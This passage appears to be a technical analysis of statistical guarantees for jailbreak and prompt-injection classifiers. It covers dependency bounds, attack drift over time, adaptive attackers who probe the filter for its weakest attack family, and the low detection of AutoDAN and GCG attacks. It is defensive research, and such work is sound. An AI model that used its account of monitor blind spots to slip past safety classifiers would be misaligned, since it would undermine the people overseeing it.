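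A dependency graph handles this case. It has a point for each family and a line between any two related families, and sets of families with no line between them must be independent. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, explain the resulting bounds, which come from Janson and from Usunier and colleagues. The proof splits the families into sets whose members are all unrelated and swaps real and ghost families within each set. The fractional chromatic number, χ, is the smallest total weight of such sets that covers every family once, when a family may divide its weight between sets. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

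R₂(f) ≤ average error on the K families + 2 Rad*(F) + √(χ × ln(1/δ) / 2K).

Rad*(F) is the Rademacher complexity computed set by set. In the last term, the effective number of families is K/χ. For the chain, χ is 2, so twelve families count as six.

The same calculation applies to the 10,329 prompts, with a line between any two that share a strategy or a request. A set of unrelated prompts can contain at most 33, one for each strategy, so χ is 313 and the effective number is 10,329/313 = 33.

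For the MTK families, χ is 3 because the three paraphrasing attacks are all related to one another. The largest group determines the penalty for every family, even those with no relatives, so the effective number is only 4, less than half the number left after merging. *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024) notes that the dependence on this kind of number can't be improved for some graphs made of separate, fully connected groups. Twelve families in four groups of three would be an example, since there would be exactly four observations if the families within each group were identical. If all families draw on the same few hundred skills and the developer doesn't treat those skills as fixed, every point is connected to every other, so the effective number is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

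### Independent blocks

Another repair suits families that arrive in order and whose dependence on one another weakens over time. It requires a mixing coefficient, β(*a*), which measures the dependence between the families up to one point in the sequence and those at least *a* places later, and is zero if they are independent. The method, which Yu published in 1994 and Shalizi and Kontorovich describe, divides the sequence into 2*M* blocks of *a* families each and keeps every other block, leaving *M* blocks with gaps between them. Treating those blocks as independent changes the probability of any event by at most (*M* − 1) × β(*a*).

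With 12 families and a = 2, there are six blocks, and the developer keeps three. Suppose β(2) is 0.01. The approximation uses 2 percentage points of the 5% allowed for error, which leaves 3. For one fixed classifier, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a bound of √(ln(1/0.03)/6), or about 0.76.

| Treatment of the twelve families | Effective number | Bound for one fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 12 | 0.35 |
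| Related families merged | 9 | 0.41 |
| Plain mean, relatives assumed identical | 7.2 | 0.46 |
| Dependency graph | 4 | 0.61 |
| Three separated blocks | 3 | 0.76 |

Blocks also require the distribution of families to stay the same over time, and they don't help when the dependence comes from a cause that never changes. Shalizi and Kontorovich calculate that if one of two equally likely sources is chosen at random at the start and kept forever, β never falls below one half, however long the gap. Nobody has measured β for jailbreaks.

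A different kind of ghost sample removes the need for gaps. *Matrix Moment and Concentration Inequalities for Martingales and Ergodic Markov Chains* (2025) defines a tangent sequence, in which each ghost comes from the same distribution as its real partner, given everything that happened before. The paper uses this sequence to make the difference between each real point and its ghost symmetric given the past. *Inference of High-dimensional Autoregressive Generalized Linear Models* (2016) describes sequential Rademacher complexity, which extends symmetrization to dependent sequences of this type. TAP's ghost would be another attack that could have appeared at the same moment, after the same earlier publications. The comparison then concerns the classifier's average error on attacks that could have appeared at past moments. Extending it to the next attack requires a further assumption about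 how the source of attacks changes.

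## What if attacks change over time or are designed against the classifier?

Attack families can be related even if nobody designed them against a particular classifier. Attackers who can test a deployed filter create a more serious problem, because their choice of family depends on f. Even if nobody studies the filter, the mix of attacks changes from month to month.

### Why the swap fails

In the family-level proof, the K real families come from μ, the developer trains f on them, and the K ghost families come from μ as well. Attackers who react to f use a different distribution, μ_f, which favours families that f misses. The proof then fails whichever distribution supplies the ghosts:

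- Ghosts from μ can still trade places with the real families, but their average error no longer equals the error on future attacks. The theorem remains true, but R₂ is the error against attackers who ignore the classifier.
- Ghosts from μ_f have the right average error, but they can't trade places with the real families.

Suppose f catches all 12 of its training families and attackers respond with 12 families that it misses. Swapping one pair puts a missed family into the training data. A classifier trained on this new sample would probably catch that family, so attackers would not have chosen it. This makes the swapped arrangement much less likely than the original, but the proof needs them to be equally likely. Leave-one-family-out relies on the same swap, so it also estimates the error against attackers who don't react.

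A weaker guarantee still holds if attackers have a limited choice. Losses are never negative, so if no family is more than c times as likely under μ_f as under μ, the expected error under μ_f is at most c × R₂(f). If an attacker draws N families from μ, tries them all and keeps the most successful, c is at most N.

### A good average with one weak family

Suppose there are 20 equally likely attack families. The classifier catches 99% of the attacks in 19 of them and 2% in the last, so R₂ is about 6%.

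| How the attacker picks a family | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| At random | 94% |
| Best of 3 random tries | 85% |
| Best of 20 random tries | 37% |
| After seeing the detection rate for every family | 2% |

With three tries, the guarantee above limits the miss rate to 18%, and the actual rate is 15%. With 20 tries, the limit is above 100%, so the guarantee no longer helps.

The MTK detector has a similar weakness. It caught 57.0% of attacks on average but only 3.4% of those in Zulu. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the detection rate for each attack family at a stated low false-alarm rate, with AUC as a supplement. Training on the weakest family may not solve the problem, because adding a family can weaken detection of the others, as it did for MTK. Attackers may also find a type of attack with a lower detection rate than any the developer knows about.

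Security researchers have repeatedly found that tests on a fixed set of attacks overstate how well a defence works against attackers who adapt to it.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured ordinary drift with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks use templates from JailbreakChat, a website where people voted on which ones worked. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten templates, favouring those with many or fast-rising votes, and added a harmful request to each. The other 900 jailbreaks came mainly from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot.

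A detector with 3 billion parameters was trained on the first month of data and left unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining it every week on all the data so far raised detection over the whole period from 95.8% to 99.7%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

The retrained detector did equally well without new human labels. Each week, the current version labelled the new prompts, and the next version trained on those labels. This worked because the attacks changed slowly. Self-labelling was less reliable when the first version was trained on only a week of human-labelled data instead of a month. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the detector then caught 97.3% of attacks with weekly retraining and 95.6% with monthly retraining, compared with 99.8% on either schedule with human labels. If the current version misses a new family of attacks, they enter the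 next training set labelled as harmless, so later versions can keep missing them.

The rise in the miss rate to 5.5% probably understates how much worse the detector does on new templates. The JailbreakChat prompts use only 76 templates, so each appears about 40 times on average, and popular templates from the first month can return in later months. If 90% of later attacks used familiar templates and the detector caught them all, an overall miss rate of 5.5% would mean it missed 55% of the attacks that used new templates.

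Piet and colleagues also tested the retrained detector on two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data, AutoDAN and GCG. Among the prompts that drew a harmful reply, it caught 10% of the AutoDAN attacks and 14% of the GCG attacks. A second system, called active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. When a reply looks harmful, this system replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. This detects a jailbreak by its effect rather than its wording. But the system acts only after the model has replied, and they suggest using it to alert human analysts to new threats.

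The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. Piet and colleagues attribute the drift to companies training their language models to resist known jailbreaks, which forces attackers to find new ones. The 5.5% therefore reflects attackers' reactions to the language models but not to the detector.

### Testing forward in time

A random hold-out can hide this kind of loss completely. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) trained a classifier with the same settings on two splits of its data. Accuracy was 100% on a random held-out tenth of the training pool and 75.5% on a test set made up mostly of three withheld attack types. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

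When attacks have dates, the developer can train on the past and test on what came later:

1. Date each attack by its first known appearance, not by when a data set included it.
2. Pick a cut-off date. Train the classifier, choose its settings and set its threshold using only attacks and harmless prompts from before that date.
3. Test on later prompts, and report the results separately for each month after the cut-off. Separate attacks that reuse an old template from those that don't.
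4. Move the cut-off forward and repeat.

Leave-one-family-out ignores the order in which attack families appeared. When the test family is an early one, the training data may include later families that built on it, which makes the test easier than the real task was at the time. A forward test, which trains on earlier attacks and tests on later ones, avoids this. It also measures how quickly the classifier becomes outdated, which helps the developer decide how often to retrain.

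A forward test still uses only one history of attacks, so nine monthly results from the same ten months are not independent. They predict the next month only if attacks keep changing at a similar pace. The test measures how attackers adapt to the classifier only if the later attackers faced that classifier or a similar one.

### Bounds with a shift term

Another response is to allow the new attacks to have a different distribution and add a term for the difference. Zhang, Zhang and Ye (2013), in *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, did this for K known sources and one target, T. They define the distance between a source S and the target as

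D(S, T) = sup |risk of f on S − risk of f on T|,

where the supremum runs over every f in F. For m prompts from each of K families and losses between 0 and 1, their result becomes, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every f in F,

R_T(f) ≤ R₀(f) + D + 2 Rad + √(ln(1/δ) / 2Km).

R_T(f) is the risk on the target, D is the average distance from the K families to the target, and Rad is the average of the two-sided complexities on the K families. Symmetrization covers only the prompt-level gap because the ghost prompts come from the known families, so D accounts for the shift to the new attacks.

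The bound doesn't need a distribution over families, and its last term is small (0.02 with 12 families, 300 prompts from each and 95% confidence). But D is at least as large as the worst family-level gap of any classifier in F, so the bound includes the quantity the developer wants to know. If F contains the phrase-matching classifier that catches every known template and no new one, D is 1. Zhang and colleagues point out that collecting more data from the sources brings the error estimate only to within D of the truth. Their experiment with several sources used artificial regression data to test how fast the gap shrinks. It didn't test whether D is small in practice.

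This bound holds even if the attacker has studied f. Its random part involves only the known families, so the inequality holds for all possible targets at once, including one chosen after training. If a developer could limit D for every attack available to the attacker, the bound would give a guarantee against adaptation.

Measuring D requires the error on the target. Zhang and colleagues show that D is at most the sum of two parts, one for differences in the inputs and one for differences in how they should be labelled. If the labelling rule stays the same, the second part is zero and the developer can estimate the first from unlabelled target prompts. The developer can't do this for an attack that nobody has written yet, because there are no prompts to use.

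Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, start from what an attacker can do to an input. A threat model lists, for each input x, all the versions of x that the attacker could submit. The adversarial risk is the expected loss when the attacker submits the worst version, so it already assumes someone who has seen the classifier. The developer trains against a source threat model S, while the real attacker has a larger one, T. The total gap is then the sum of two parts, much like the decomposition into prompt-level and family-level gaps:

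L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [L_T(f) − L_S(f)] + [L_S(f) − L̂_S(f)].

Here L is the true adversarial risk and L̂ is its average on the sample. To bound the first part, Dai and colleagues split the classifier into an encoder h, which turns an input into a list of features, and a final layer that turns features into a label. The variation V(h, T) is the average, over inputs, of the largest distance between the features of any two versions of the same input. If the final layer's output changes at most σ times as fast as the features, and the loss at most ρ times as fast as the output, then

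L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T).

The proof is that T includes every version in S, so the worst versions under S and T both belong to T, and their features differ by at most the allowed variation. With ρ = 1, σ = 2 and a variation of 0.05, the larger threat model, T, adds at most 10 percentage points.

V(h, T) is again unknown, because computing it requires every version the attacker could submit. Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function, a rule that limits the variation under T once the variation under S is known, for every encoder in the class. This assumption about the attacker can be false. If S contains only the unmodified input, the variation under S is zero for every encoder, while the variation under T can be large. In a safety classifier, an encoder might give all paraphrases of a request nearly the same features but give its cipher translations very different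 ones, so low variation on paraphrases would not limit the variation on ciphers.

The idea can still help in training. Dai and colleagues penalized image classifiers for variation on known attacks, which often made them more robust to stronger attacks not used in training.

### Ghosts with the same past

Sequential symmetrization makes the swap of real and ghost attacks valid again. *Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* (2011) explains that, for forecasting, an independent copy of the data lacks the symmetry that the proof needs. *Sequential Complexities and Uniform Martingale Laws of Large Numbers* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2013) therefore uses a tangent sequence, as for attacks that depend on one another. At each time t, the real attack z_t and its ghost z′_t are independent draws from the same distribution, given the real attacks z₁, …, z_{t−1}. The draws can also be conditioned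 on the classifiers that the developer has already deployed, so the attacker may have studied them.

The latest pair can now trade places without changing any probabilities. Swapping an earlier pair changes the past of every later attack, so the proof has to draw the later pairs again for each possible result. This produces a tree that branches in two at each step, according to the random sign. For 12 attacks it has 4,095 positions. Let z_t(σ) be the attack reached at step t by following the first t − 1 signs. The sequential Rademacher complexity is

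Rad_seq(F) = sup E sup (1/n) Σ σ_t ℓ(f, z_t(σ)),

where the outer supremum is over all trees and the inner one is over all f in F. If every position at the same step held the same attack, the inner part would be the ordinary complexity on n attacks. Rakhlin and colleagues prove that, for any source of attacks,

E sup (1/n) Σ [E_t ℓ(f, z_t) − ℓ(f, z_t)] ≤ 2 Rad_seq(F).

E_t averages over the attacks that could have come at time t, given what came before. If the right-hand side is small, a classifier that made few errors on the attacks it faced would also have done well, on average, against the alternatives at the same times. The attacks don't have to be independent or come from a fixed distribution, and each z_t can be a whole attack family. Rakhlin and colleagues also prove a lower bound, so the result can't be improved by much more than a constant factor for the worst source of attacks.

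For a short list of classifiers that was complete before the first attack, the earlier bound of √(ln M / 2n) for the best of M candidates still holds, because Hoeffding's lemma applies to each attack given the past. For 100 candidates and 12 families, the bound is again 0.44.

Richer sets can be much harder to control. Even the choice of a single threshold, which was easy with independent attacks, can fail:

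1. The first attack scores 1 or 0.5, with equal probability.
2. Each later attack either gets the same score as the one before or scores lower, by half the previous step: 0.25, then 0.125, and so on.
3. After n attacks, the developer sets the threshold so that the classifier just catches the lowest score so far. It then catches every attack in the sample.
4. Whenever the score stayed the same, the lower score that could have come instead is below this threshold, because all the later reductions together are smaller than that one step.

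On average, the score stays the same at half of the steps, and at each of those steps there was a 50% chance of an attack that the final threshold would miss. The observed error is 0, but the average error on the attacks that could have come is 25%, however large n is. Rakhlin and Sridharan give a mirrored version of this construction in *On Martingale Extensions of Vapnik–Chervonenkis Theory with Applications to Online Learning*. They put the expected gap at one half, but one quarter is correct, because no step can contribute more than one half and on average only half of the steps contribute.

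Scores with unlimited precision cause the problem. If the developer rounds scores to 1,000 levels, there are at most 1,001 different thresholds, and the bound for a finite list gives 0.03 for 3,272 attacks and 0.54 for 12 families.

Linear probes with limited weights avoid this problem because the sequential complexity of their scores is of the same order as the ordinary complexity. The known proofs are less useful for calculating a numerical bound. *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities* (Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) gives a general rule for getting from the complexity of the scores to that of the losses, but for 12 families this rule multiplies the complexity by more than 600.

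### From past attacks to the next one

The sequential bound doesn't restrict what comes at time n + 1. If attackers use only ciphers for 12 rounds and then switch to role-play, the earlier classifier that catches only ciphers makes no errors and has no gap over those 12 rounds, but it misses the next attack.

Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, add the missing piece as a discrepancy term. Give the past attacks weights q₁, …, qₙ that add up to 1. The discrepancy is

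disc(q) = sup (E_{n+1} ℓ(f, z_{n+1}) − Σ q_t E_t ℓ(f, z_t)),

the largest amount by which the expected loss on the next attack can exceed the weighted average of the expected losses on past ones. Their bound for the next attack adds this discrepancy to the weighted average of the observed losses, along with terms for complexity and luck. With independent draws from a fixed distribution, the discrepancy is zero. In the example with the switch to role-play, it is 1.

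Putting more weight on recent attacks may reduce the discrepancy, but it leaves less data. For one fixed classifier and 95% confidence, the term for luck rises from 0.35 with equal weights on 12 families to 0.71 with all the weight on the last three. Kuznetsov and Mohri show how to estimate the discrepancy from past data under additional assumptions, but an attacker who can change methods at any time can make that estimate useless.

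A developer who keeps retraining can aim for a different kind of guarantee. In online learning, the developer deploys a classifier f_t in each round, the attacker responds, and the developer updates. The average regret after n rounds is

(1/n) [Σ ℓ(f_t, z_t) − min Σ ℓ(f, z_t)],

where the minimum is over all fixed classifiers in F. Rakhlin and Sridharan report that, for a standard loss, the best achievable regret against the worst attacker lies between the sequential complexity and twice that amount. Low regret means doing nearly as well as the best single classifier in hindsight. If that classifier would have missed 30% of the attacks, an average regret of 0.05 still means missing 35%.

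Retraining on all past attacks doesn't always achieve low regret. Suppose one classifier catches only ciphers, another catches only role-play, and in each round the developer deploys the one with fewer errors so far. An attacker who sees which one is deployed can always use the kind of attack it misses. The deployed classifier then misses every attack, while either classifier used in every round would have missed about half. If the developer instead chooses by a coin flip that the attacker can't predict, the expected miss rate falls to half. *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) notes that some sets of classifiers allow low regret but not by minimizing past errors, and that the known methods for such sets are quite complex.

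The problem is easier when there is a limit on how fast attacks can change. In *Online Learning*, Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011) study attacks that range from independent draws to the worst case, including attacks that can move only a small distance δ in each round. For linear losses, with the classifier and the attack both represented by vectors of length at most 1, they show that the average regret over n rounds is at most 2δ/√n. With δ = 0.1 and 40 weekly rounds, that is about 0.03. Weekly retraining kept up with the slow drift on JailbreakChat, but the same detector caught only 10% to 14% of the successful AutoDAN and GCG attacks, which were a much larger change.
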